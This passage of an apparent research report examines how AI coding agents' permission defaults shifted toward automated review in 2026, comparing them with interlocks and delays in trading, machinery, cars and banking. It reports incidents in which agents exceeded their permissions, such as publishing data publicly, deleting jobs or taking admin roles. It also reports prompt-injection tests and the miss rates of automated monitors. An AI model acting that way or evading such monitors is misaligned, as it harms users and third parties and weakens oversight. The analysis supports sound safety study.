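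After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. Domingos and Han had predicted fewer Unsafe moves at 90% than at 60%, but found no detectable difference. Players' appetite for risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices.

The other player's last move predicted players' choices much better. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the other player chose Unsafe as after they chose Safe. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one. If developers react in the same way, one company's decision to drop its prompts could spread through the industry even if no customers had switched.

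The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, players further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe next, and players further behind were more likely to. But this result was borderline in one version of the analysis and could have been due to chance in another. In a simpler version that averaged over all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution against treating them as causal.

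*Humans Are More Diverse* repeated the race with seven language models as players. The models' average shares of Unsafe moves in the first five rounds ranged from 17% to 83%, compared with 56% for people, and the models shared no common strategy.

The experiment can't test whether speed attracts customers, because its rules guarantee that the faster player wins. Its players also risked a few pounds of their own winnings and couldn't hurt anyone else. Still, the experiment suggests that developers who believe they are in a race may copy each other's shortcuts, even if they aren't in one.

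### Buyers who want control

Corporate customers appear to want a say in how much freedom an agent has, though this doesn't always mean they want permission prompts. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams in August 2026, it initially kept the mode opt-in for Enterprise customers so that their administrators could review the change. Administrators can also lock the permission modes. Both measures suggest that large customers care about more than speed.

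The customers Anthropic names in its post used that control to reduce prompts. Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and were moving towards bypassing the checks entirely. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Adobe's merchandising team lets the agent build and check web pages without interruption, and its engineers review the finished changes. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the feature, so they don't represent buyers in general. They do show that a company that wants oversight can replace step-by-step approval with automated review and an inspection of the final result.

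Anthropic also advertises its agents' safety by comparing them with a competitor's. It commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs in which web pages and other content contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode, whereas 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the automated-review mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI has since updated that mode, so the gap may have changed. Anthropic probably published the comparison because it expected buyers to care. But here the companies are competing on the quality of automated review, which could make agents safer without giving a person any more time to step in.

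Some experienced programmers argue for slower agents. Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, endorses much of an essay by Mario Zechner, who created the Pi framework that OpenClaw uses. Zechner argues that human programmers write slowly, which limits how many mistakes they can introduce in a day. A group of agents has no such limit, he says, so small mistakes pile up until nobody understands the program. He advises programmers to cap how much code their agents generate each day "in line with your ability to actually review the code".

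Zechner wants users to set their own rate limit on agents to keep the program understandable. A prompt before each command doesn't do that. Zechner also wants people to write the most important parts by hand. Willison isn't convinced by that, but agrees that programmers need a new balance between speed and careful thought. These two opinions don't show how many customers would choose a slower product, and a programmer could follow Zechner's advice by using a fast agent for part of the day and then stopping.

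Occasional stops have broader support. Most developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted an agent to check with them before risky changes. But people who say this may still buy an agent that never checks with them, especially if their employer judges them by output.

Developers could test whether slowdowns make customers leave by randomly assigning new customers an agent with frequent prompts, a few prompts before drastic actions, or timed holds, and comparing how many cancel within three months. They could use the same records to check whether customers leave after an agent deletes their data, and whether such accidents lose a developer more business than the prompts do. Anthropic may already have some of the necessary data, since its individual and Team customers got the new default before its Enterprise customers did. Comparing cancellations between those groups would give only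 a rough answer, because large companies have different needs and take longer to change suppliers.

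## How developers changed their defaults in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each added automated review by a second model to their coding agents. In August, Anthropic made this review the default in Claude Code. Users can still choose approval prompts, but the new default applies to everyone who has never chosen a setting.

### How firmly people keep a default

People tend to stay with whatever option is already selected. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice, covering 73,675 people. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points. If 40% of users would turn on a confirmation themselves, an effect of that size would mean about 67% keep it when it is on by default.

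Across all 58 comparisons, including choices about amounts such as how much to donate, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), but results varied widely. Opt-out clearly raised uptake in 46 comparisons, made no detectable difference in ten and lowered uptake in two.

Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three reasons defaults work. People may take the default as a recommendation, see it as something they already have, or keep it because changing it takes effort. With approval prompts, keeping the default takes more effort than changing it. Someone enrolled in a pension plan by default can leave it alone for years, but a user whose agent asks by default has to answer every prompt. At the eight seconds per prompt that Yan measured, twenty prompts take nearly three minutes, while changing modes in Claude Code takes a key press or two.

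Defaults may also weaken when people have time to think. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found that defaults had a larger effect on people who decided quickly and little or no effect on those who took longer. Users of a coding agent have weeks to reconsider their permission mode, and every permission prompt reminds them to. The usage records fit this explanation, as a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypass mode while Manual was still the default.

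Auto mode will probably be a more durable default, because the developer recommends it and keeping it takes no effort. Users see a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode by default, but after that only a label in the status bar shows which mode they are in. Those who would be better off with prompts may never think about switching.

### Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the post that introduced the feature, called the existing defaults "purposefully conservative". Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and shell command, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic first released auto mode in late March 2026, as a research preview (*Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026*, 2026). Users had to turn it on, and Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. Less than five months later, it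 was the default for most individual customers.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| Late March | Auto mode appears as an opt-in preview, at first only on the Team plan |
| Early June | Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft can opt in |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25 September | It becomes the default for customers of other cloud providers and for users who have turned off usage reporting |
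| 28 September | It becomes the default on every plan, including Enterprise |
| Late October | Rollout begins as the default in most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team |

Business customers kept the old default for about six weeks longer than everyone else. Anthropic had said in August that it planned to move them within a month. The September dates come from Anthropic's changelog (Anthropic, 2026). Organisations with the HIPAA settings remained an exception.

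Anthropic moved users with no saved setting to auto mode. It made the others a one-time offer to switch, and left those who declined in their chosen mode. On the day of the announcement, it also stopped charging Pro, Max and Team subscribers for the extra tokens that automated review uses. In September it largely extended this to Enterprise and API customers.

The change affected clarifying questions as well as approval prompts. According to Anthropic, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. Yet most developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted an agent to stop when its instructions were ambiguous, and they may now get fewer of those stops.

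In a release that summer, Anthropic renamed the mode that asks about everything from "default" to "Manual", some weeks before it stopped being the default. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported that the company still advises people to review high-risk changes themselves, such as those to production systems (the live systems that customers use) or critical infrastructure. Under the new default, users have to remember this advice when such a change comes up.

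### Codex

OpenAI's Codex already asked for approval less often. In its default mode, it could read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands in a sandbox without asking, but it needed approval for anything outside the sandbox, such as connecting to a website. The alternative was Full Access, in which the software enforced no limits. In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, which lets a second agent answer the requests to leave the sandbox.

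In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that frequent prompts make users less safe. Frustrated users switch to Full Access, write rules that allow too much, or approve commands they don't understand. Among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that launches Codex in YOLO mode.

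OpenAI says that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In its example of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval in either mode. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked after the other three. Three stops instead of 720 is a 240-fold reduction, although OpenAI notes that the ratio depends on the work and the setup.

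This measures interruptions, not accidents. OpenAI also checked whether Auto-review would approve requests that users had approved, and it did so 99.1% of the time, which suggests it will rarely obstruct users. But this is weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI says some users approve commands without understanding them.

By the end of April, Auto-review accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app inside the company. Trębacz and colleagues want agents that people can eventually trust with the same permissions as employees. They place this in the "far future", which they say in a footnote may mean late 2026.

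In an 8 May post about its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) described Auto-review as a feature that users turn on, so Codex then still asked a person by default.

So did most of the agent products that Wang and colleagues had examined in April.

### Convenience or better protection

These changes can be seen as a victory for convenience. Both companies earn more when customers give their agents more work, and approval prompts limit how much an agent can do while its user is away. Anthropic's announcement lists hours-long runs of Claude Opus 5 as a benefit of the new default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic's site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

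The people who set the default are also unusual users. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that he and his team had used auto mode exclusively for many months and that he "couldn't imagine going back to permission prompts" (Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default*). Engineers who build an agent know how it tends to behave and can probably undo its mistakes more easily than a new customer can.

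The order of events supports a kinder interpretation, that Anthropic was not interested only in speed. It could have made bypass mode the default much earlier. Instead, it kept prompts as the default while the only way to avoid them was to remove most checks, even though many users were removing them. It changed the default once it had a replacement, and after automated review had done better in its test with paid testers.

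Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode blocked while its own staff were using it. In one case, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public website. In another, Claude was about to delete training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone had asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. These cases show that the check stops some serious mistakes, but not how many it misses.

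Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to test its auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved auto mode in response, and Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

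Claude got a perfect score with auto mode in Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection test, but only 0.09% of attacks succeeded even in bypass mode, so the models themselves resisted almost all of them. Automated review helped Codex much more. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access, and Auto-review cut that rate by about 70%.

Neither firm compared automated review with human review, so that comparison relies on Anthropic's own studies. The evidence still favours the kinder interpretation for programmers who were approving nearly everything, because they gave up a check that rarely worked. The evidence is much weaker for the October extension to other Claude apps. Anthropic notes that its published data apply only to Claude Code, and people who use an agent for documents or correspondence face different risks from programmers.

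### Prompts that came back, and one that lasted six days

Anthropic has also added confirmations. In early June, Anthropic (2026) made Claude Code ask before writing files that can run code, such as those a computer runs at startup, even in accept edits mode. In the release that renamed Manual mode, it stopped Claude from continuing by default when a user didn't answer one of its questions. Since late October, users reviewing a list of blocked actions can't approve one that is too long to read in full on the screen.

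On 29 September Anthropic made auto mode the default for some customers' unattended runs, in which a program starts the agent and nobody is at the keyboard. On 16 October it changed the default for those runs back to Manual. When nobody is there to answer a prompt, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval, unless the customer has approved the action in advance or set up another way to answer prompts.

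Anthropic also replaced some prompts with refusals. On 3 November Claude Code began asking before it sent the user's account email address over the network. Six days later Anthropic replaced that prompt with an automatic refusal that covers far fewer commands, so that other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop. In October it had made a similar change to bypass mode in the desktop app and the VS Code extension, where Claude Code now refuses dangerous deletions at once instead of asking.

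A refusal protects a user's files at least as well as an unanswered confirmation prompt, and it lets the agent continue with the rest of the job. As more work runs unattended, developers will probably replace more confirmations with refusals. Users can then no longer approve the blocked action, which matters when the agent is right and has no other way to do what they wanted.

Claude Code supports add-ons called mods, which can alter how the agent itself works. Since 9 November, a mod's own actions no longer trigger approval prompts, even if the user has written a rule requiring one. Rules that forbid an action outright still apply, as do the organisation's policies. This change is harder to defend because the affected users had asked for confirmation, so it can't be explained as replacing a prompt that people ignored.

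### Where employers keep a person involved

OpenAI's rules for its own staff are stricter than the choices it offers customers. Its administrators require Codex to stay in the sandbox, and employees can't switch it to Full Access. It also needs approval before connecting to an unfamiliar internet domain. OpenAI uses Auto-review in addition to these limits.

Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro disliked approving permission prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous. Before auto mode existed, the engineer Kai Zhou built a substitute in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. He dropped it when auto mode came out and now uses auto mode for all his coding. But when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, he approves each action himself. Nuro's engineers also block the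 most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents.

Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll software company Gusto, mostly works in sessions of about twenty minutes, so he had little need for longer runs. He wanted the pace of bypass mode with less danger from a bad prompt or hidden instructions. For work on production infrastructure, he still switches to accept edits mode and checks each action by hand. He says he weighs the time saved against what the agent could get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be". His reasoning is close to the inequality in the theory section, with H large enough to justify the time spent checking.

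Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. His exception and Zhou's both cover actions that affect other people. Under the simple model, users should neglect harm to others, but a clumsy message also embarrasses its sender, so part of that harm comes back to the user. When an agent deletes strangers' data, the harm doesn't come back to the user in this way. Even these customers, whom Vorwerck chose to promote auto mode, kept a few confirmations.

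Amazon added a human check after a series of outages in its online retail business. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, quotes a Financial Times report from March on the outages. In a briefing note seen by the newspaper, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The note listed such changes as one of several factors in the outages. The newspaper had also reported a separate case from December 2025 at Amazon's cloud business, where engineers let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes and it deleted and recreated an environment, interrupting a cost calculator for 13 hours.

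This kind of sign-off avoids some problems of the approval prompt. The reviewer sees a whole change instead of one command and isn't the person waiting for the result, and the junior engineer can't turn the review off. But the review comes after the agent has finished writing, so it wouldn't stop an agent with direct access to a live system. It also moves the burden to senior staff. At ten minutes a change, reviewing five changes a day from each of eight juniors takes almost seven hours. A senior engineer with that load will either hold up the work, in effect rate-limiting the agents, or start skimming.

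Employers also push against slowdowns. A manager at Meta told Orosz that the company now considers each engineer's token use when assessing performance. Engineers who expect to be judged on how heavily they use AI have a reason to choose settings that keep their agents running, whatever the company's policy on caution.

### Browsing and buying

Agents that use a web browser can spend money and submit forms, and the user can't undo these actions by restoring an earlier version. Anthropic has loosened some confirmations for its browser tool, Claude in Chrome, and tightened others. In mid-September it let Claude Code in auto mode skip the tool's separate check on each website if automated review had approved the action. In October it made the VS Code extension ask before browser actions in every session, although once the user allows a site, the extension doesn't ask about it again during that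 session.

Anthropic publishes a long list of actions that auto mode in Claude Code blocks by default, from mass deletion to changes in a website's address records. The list doesn't include purchases, which is unsurprising for a programming tool, but it shows that a default built for code won't necessarily cover shopping. The rules in the other Claude apps may differ.

The service that receives the order can require a confirmation itself. Companies that connect their own tools to Claude Code can mark a tool as needing the user's direct involvement. Claude Code then asks the user, even in auto mode or when the user has written a rule allowing that tool. Railway's 48-hour grace period also applies whatever mode the user chooses. A shop that has to deal with disputed orders would have a reason to require confirmation, but it might lose sales to a shop that didn't.

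## Slowdowns in other industries: exchanges, machines, cars and banks

Stock exchanges, carmakers and banks have also had to weigh safety against speed and convenience. They introduced delays or interlocks (devices that stop a machine from running until a condition is met), which customers accepted, avoided or had abolished. None of these cases involves an AI agent, and one of the delays is far too short for a person to use. But several have been tested for years, whereas the current defaults of coding agents are only months old.

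### A delay that traders can avoid by going elsewhere

IEX, an American stock exchange, is known for its "speed bump", which Fortune's *SEC Approves New National Stock Exchange To Rival NYSE, Nasdaq* (2016) describes as a delay of 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) on all incoming and outgoing orders. The delay protects people whose orders are waiting on the exchange. Suppose a share falls from $10.00 to $9.99 elsewhere while a buyer on IEX is still offering $10.00. Without the delay, a very fast trader could sell to that buyer at the old price, a practice known as latency arbitrage. Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel’s Petition Against IEX Options* explains that the exchange can often update the buyer's price before the delayed order arrives.

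The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved IEX as an exchange in June 2016, ten months after it applied. The SEC also issued a new interpretation of its rules that requires other trading venues to honour prices even when they are subject to a small delay (SEC, 2016). Without this interpretation, other venues might have ignored IEX's prices because they took longer to reach.

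The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had opposed IEX's application, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American*. But in July 2017 it introduced a delay of the same length on NYSE American, its smaller exchange for growing companies, and removed it in November 2019. NYSE (2019) published these figures for shares listed on NYSE American.

| | Before the delay | With the delay |
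|---|---|---|
| NYSE American's share of trading | 12.1% | 11.5% |
| Average gap between its buying and selling prices | 2.08% | 2.92% |
| Average number of shares on offer at the best price | 2,762 | 1,197 |

The exchange told the regulator that the delay had not interested any company in listing there or led traders to send it more business (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE American LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness*, 2019).

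The figures are weak evidence that the delay made trading worse, because in 2017 NYSE American also moved to a new computer system, replaced floor-based trading with fully automated trading, and withdrew several order types. In its 2019 announcement, the exchange credited the better earlier results partly to the human market makers it had lost. Its share of trading barely changed, so the delay seems to have attracted or driven away few traders.

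IEX has kept its delay and grown. By its own count, it handled 8.6% of trading on American exchanges in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.3% of all share trading including private venues. Some of this growth has little to do with the delay. *IEX Grows Displayed Market Share* (Basar, 2025) reports that IEX's share of trading at publicly displayed prices tripled in the months after June 2024, when the exchange introduced new pricing tiers. IEX's president argued that the delay had also helped, because it lets firms post prices with more confidence. In May 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the approval of an IEX options exchange with a similar design, rejecting a challenge by the trading firm Citadel Securities (*Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

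A slower product can therefore keep a minority of customers for ten years without a law that forces rivals to slow down too. But IEX's delay is very short. An agent that paused for 350 microseconds before each of 20,000 actions would lose only seven seconds in total, and each pause would be too short for anyone to step in. Traders also choose the delay for their own benefit, because it protects them from faster machines, while users don't have that reason to choose an approval prompt that mainly protects strangers.

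### Why exchanges that sell speed keep the race going

IEX was a newcomer, and the large exchanges have shown little interest in slowing trade down. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) explains why with a model of how exchanges earn money. They earn only about $0.0001 per share from each side of a trade, and much more from faster data feeds and from letting traders put their computers next to the exchange's own. Budish and colleagues estimate that the three main exchange groups earned $675 million to $790 million from selling speed in 2015.

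The slower design in their model is a series of very frequent auctions. The exchange collects the orders that arrive within a tiny interval and processes them together, so arriving a microsecond earlier gives a trader no advantage. (They consider IEX's delay only a partial solution.) If one exchange adopts the auctions, investors get better prices there and all trading moves to it, so it can charge a profitable fee. Once a second exchange copies the design, competition drives the fees back to zero. Neither exchange can then sell speed, and both earn less than they did at the start.

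This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the exchanges do best if all of them stay fast, but each is tempted to slow down alone. In the payoff table for agent developers, each developer is instead tempted to drop a slowdown. Repetition helps exchanges avoid a slowdown, though it could help developers keep one.

An exchange will stay fast if

ρ × W ≤ S

where S is what it earns from speed in each period, W is what it would earn as the only slow exchange, and ρ is the share of all future income, in present value, that arrives before rivals can copy it. Suppose W is 10 a year and S is 2, so the exchange needs a ρ above 0.2 to switch. If it values each year's income at 90% of the year before, the first year makes up 10% of the total, the first two 19% and the first three 27%. It would switch only if it expected to have the slow design to itself for about three years.

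A new exchange has no speed revenue to lose, so it gains from entering with the slow design if ρ × W exceeds the cost of entry. That cost can be large. IEX is thought to have raised over $100 million before its approval. The only proposal that fully addressed latency arbitrage came in 2017 from the Chicago Stock Exchange, which was very small and earned little from speed. Larger exchanges fought the proposal. NYSE's parent group then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018.

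Budish and colleagues conclude that a regulator could encourage the first exchange to slow down, for example by barring rivals from copying its design for a time, and would not need to order every exchange to do so. By their rough estimate, one or two years of protection might be enough. They doubt that investors will solve the problem themselves, because latency arbitrage costs an investor only about 0.005% of the value of a trade, although this adds up to around $5 billion a year worldwide.

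Two features of the model don't fit AI agents. Traders can send each order to whichever exchange has the best price, so a better design attracts business at once, but a company can't easily switch coding agents from one task to the next. New exchanges also earn money differently from established ones. Agent developers who charge by the token earn more when their agents keep running, but a new developer would probably charge the same way, so it would have no special reason to slow its agents down.

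The point about small, scattered losses fits AI agents better. If careless agents do a little damage to many outsiders, each outsider may lose too little to complain, let alone pay for a safer agent.

### Machine guards that workers disable

An interlocked guard on a milling machine stops the cutting tool whenever someone opens the door, so it interrupts work as an approval prompt does. Germany's statutory accident insurers suspected from their accident investigations that workers often disabled such devices on purpose, and they sponsored a study of metalworking firms in 2004 and 2005. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports the results. About 37% of the protective devices were bypassed, temporarily or permanently, according to a summary in KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012). Bypassing was widespread on newer machines as well as obsolete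 ones.

These workers were risking injury to themselves and their colleagues. In the inequality for approval prompts, H (the user's own loss) included the risk of losing fingers, and many users still removed the safeguard. This suggests that personal risk won't always persuade people to keep a slowdown that gets in the way many times a day.

The reasons had more to do with the machines than with the workers' attitudes. KANBrief explains that many machines offered no safe way to set up a job, adjust the tool or find a fault. A worker who needs to see where a cut goes wrong has to open the door, but the machine doesn't run with the door open. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, an article produced with the insurers, Hofmann (2022) also blames most bypassing on the design of the machine's protection. If a guard makes operation or cleaning difficult or impossible, workers come to see it as harassment.

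Under the international standard ISO 14119, which covers interlocks on machine guards, designers should reduce the motive for defeating an interlock as well as make defeating it harder. For example, a machine may have a set-up mode that slows the tool while the door is open instead of stopping it, so the worker can do the job without defeating the interlock.

It is unclear how much the standard has reduced bypassing. The insurers' research institute, IFA, calls the study from 2004 and 2005 the only systematic one on the subject. It later surveyed 839 people, but recruited them through trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media (DGUV), so comparing its results with the earlier 37% would be weak evidence of a trend.

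A sandbox is the closest thing coding agents have to a set-up mode. Approval prompts and guards also fail for a similar reason, since both block routine work as well as dangerous work. However, the 37% figure includes every device that anyone had ever defeated, even for an hour, so it is most comparable to the 62% of Claude Code users who had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again".

Bridging a switch on a machine also takes tools and some knowledge, and a safety inspector may notice it, while changing an agent's permission mode takes a key press. If people bypassed more than a third of guards despite the effort of bridging a switch, developers should expect users to remove an equally obstructive prompt more often.

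### The seat-belt interlock

American cars of the 1974 model year would not start unless the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), the belt had to be fastened after someone sat down, so leaving it permanently buckled behind one's back no longer worked. Because every carmaker had to install this interlock, none could lose buyers to a rival without one, whereas an agent developer that keeps its confirmation prompts can lose users to a rival that drops them.

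Many owners got around the interlock anyway. The law barred dealers from disabling it, so owners did it themselves or found someone else to do it. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, who had bypassed hers, wrote in *Auto Seat Belts* that 41% of drivers of 1974 models had found a way around it, citing the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Schlafly was campaigning against the rule, but her figure is close to the government's own. In a March 1974 notice, quoted in a letter reposted on the forum thread *Doing some research seatbelt interlock*, the regulator put proper belt use in these cars at 60% or less and expected the rate to fall as more people learned to disable the system.

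The interlock still had a large effect. One study found that 48% of drivers of 1974 cars wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 7% in 1973 cars, which only had a buzzer (Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars*). So even if four in ten people remove a safeguard, it can protect many of the others, who would not have switched it on themselves.

Congress received many complaints and abolished the requirement in October 1974, about a year after the cars went on sale. From February 1975, new cars needed only a warning light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. A later government survey found that about 20% of people wore belts, down from 25% three years earlier, and that use was lower in each new model year from 1975 to 1977 (Automotive Fleet).

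The regulator had little evidence to support the interlock. The National Academies found that it had introduced the system without extensive study or pilot testing, and they could trace only one earlier study that the regulator had funded. The regulator's larger study of rental customers and private owners ran from November 1973 to March 1975 (NHTSA), ending five months after Congress had decided the matter.

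The repeal law also stopped the regulator from requiring similar technology, and the National Academies reported that the ban still applied some thirty years later. By then about 75% of Americans wore seat belts, helped by state laws that made drivers responsible for buckling up.

A rule that forced every developer to make its agents ask before every action could meet the same fate. It would end the competitive pressure to drop prompts, but users would be just as annoyed, and they could use their votes to oppose it. The rule might also discredit a better one that required confirmation only before drastic actions. However, a seat belt mainly protects the person wearing it, so opponents could present the interlock as the government meddling in a private choice. That argument is weaker against a prompt that stops an agent from deleting other people's data.

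### Speed assistance that returns at each start

The European Union chose a milder design for a later safety system. Intelligent speed assistance uses cameras, map data or both to find the speed limit, and warns drivers who exceed it. FIA European Bureau's *Assessment of ADAS and DCAS* (2026) notes that all newly registered vehicles in the EU have had to include it since July 2024. Drivers can switch it off, but it turns back on when they next start the car.

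This is stricter than an ordinary opt-out because a driver can't switch the system off permanently. Someone who dislikes it and makes two trips a day has to switch it off 730 times a year. But it is much easier to tolerate than the interlock because it never prevents anyone from driving.

Surveys disagree widely about how often drivers use the switch.

| Survey | Drivers asked | Switch off speed assistance | Switch off lane keeping |
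|---|---|---|---|
| Which?, January 2025 | 1,584 car owners in the UK | Nearly half, at least some of the time | 42% |
| Brake, March 2025 | 2,016 car drivers | 10.9% | |
| German Road Safety Council, reported March 2026 | Over 500 truck drivers in Germany | 16% | 56% |

Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars* gives the consumer group's sample and wording, and GB News' *Drivers warn of 'terrifying' car features that make steering wheel 'suddenly spin'* gives its figure for speed assistance. The road safety charity's much lower figure comes from Brake's *Choosing a new vehicle*. The figures may differ because "at least some of the time" includes anyone who switched the system off once, or because many drivers in the charity's survey had cars without it. None of the surveys compares the EU design, which switches back on automatically, with one that stays off, so they can't show how much difference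 the automatic return makes.

The surveys are more informative about why drivers switch these systems off. Most people who disabled speed assistance told Which? that they didn't need it, while half of those who disabled lane keeping found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. In ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026), 56% of the truck drivers surveyed switched off lane keeping, which can act at any moment on a narrow road, but only 5% switched off emergency braking, which rarely acts. The British testing body Thatcham Research has also warned that drivers may switch speed assistance off if it keeps getting the limit wrong (Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them*).

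Developers could easily copy the automatic return by turning an agent's confirmations back on at the start of each session, even if the user had turned them off in the last one. This would have helped the Cursor user who turned off deletion protection for one task and later lost most of a project. It would do less for people who leave one session running for days, and those who start every session in bypass mode would soon write a script to turn it on automatically.

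### Holding a bank transfer

Banks come closest to a slowdown that gives a person time to step in. In January 2022, after a wave of phishing (messages that trick people into revealing their passwords), Singapore's financial regulator (MAS) and banking association (ABS) announced measures that included a delay of at least 12 hours before a customer could activate a new soft token, the phone app that approves logins and payments. A thief who uses a stolen password to set up a token on another phone must therefore wait, and if someone asks to change the contact details in the meantime, the bank alerts the real customer.

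Customers can't switch this delay off, but they rarely encounter it, because it applies when someone sets up a token, for example on a new phone. Banks also apply it only to certain actions. MariBank's *What is the 12 hour soft token cooling off period* says customers can't raise transaction limits, change contact details, or change the password and PIN during the 12 hours. DBS's *Cooling Period for selected digibank transactions* advises customers to add a new payee or raise a limit at least a day in advance.

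In October 2025, Singapore's banks added a second hold for accounts with at least S$50,000. According to Abdul Aziz's *Singapore Banks to Impose 24-Hour Cooling Off Period on Suspicious Transactions*, a bank can hold a transfer for a day or block it if it would bring the total withdrawn over 24 hours to more than half the balance. Someone who starts with S$60,000 and sends S$20,000 could then send another S$5,000, but sending another S$15,000 would trigger the rule. Because the rule counts the total withdrawn, it applies whether a thief takes the money in one transfer or many small ones. A cap on an AI agent's deletions could likewise count the total data lost.

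British law used to limit such holds by requiring banks to complete payments within a set time. New regulations relaxed this requirement from 30 October 2024. They apply to cases in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money (FCA, 2024). If a customer orders a payment on Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to find reasonable grounds for suspicion. It can then hold the payment until the end of Friday, but for no longer than it needs to decide what to do (Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024)).

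The regulations permit these holds but don't require them. Linklaters' *UK plans to slow down payments where fraud is suspected* points out that banks have their own reason to use them, because they increasingly have to compensate victims. Banks also have a reason not to overuse them, because a bank that delays a payment must cover any interest or charges the delay causes. The bank therefore bears much of the loss from both fraud and delays, whereas a developer that chooses an agent's defaults bears much less of the loss when the agent acts too quickly or too slowly.

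The holds have survived in both countries, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of their effect on fraud in either. People in Singapore still lost at least S$14.2 million to phishing in 2023 (FF News), but that figure doesn't show how much they would have lost without the 12-hour delay. Even a sharp fall in losses would be hard to attribute to the delay, because the banks introduced it together with other measures, such as removing clickable links from their emails and text messages.

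### Which slowdowns lasted

A legal mandate was neither enough to keep a slowdown in place nor always necessary. Federal law required the seat-belt interlock, which lasted about a year, while IEX has kept a voluntary delay for ten years. Whether a slowdown lasts seems to depend more on how often it gets in the way. Drivers had to deal with the interlock on every trip and metalworkers with their machine guards at every adjustment, and both groups found ways around them. A bank customer, by contrast, may go a year without a hold. This fits the simple model of approval prompts, in which people keep the rare prompt before a drastic action and discard the routine ones.

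The slowdowns that companies kept by choice protected their own customers or saved the companies money. IEX sells its delay to the people it protects, and slowdowns reduce what British banks pay in compensation. None of the four industries offers a clear example of companies keeping a burdensome slowdown mainly to benefit strangers without a legal requirement. Speed assistance does protect strangers, including pedestrians, but European cars have it because the law requires it. Brake's *Vehicle safety technology* reports that two-thirds of drivers would pay more for features that protect themselves and their passengers, but that finding does not cover features that protect people outside the car.

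Four industries are a small sample, and the European requirement and the British holds date only from 2024, so they could still fail. Bank holds may also become harder to tolerate once agents make the payments. A person might add a new payee a few times a year and can plan a day ahead, but an agent that buys from dozens of new suppliers a week would run into the hold constantly. Its owner would then want the hold removed for the same reason drivers wanted theirs removed in 1974.

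## Law, liability and industry norms that could keep delays in place

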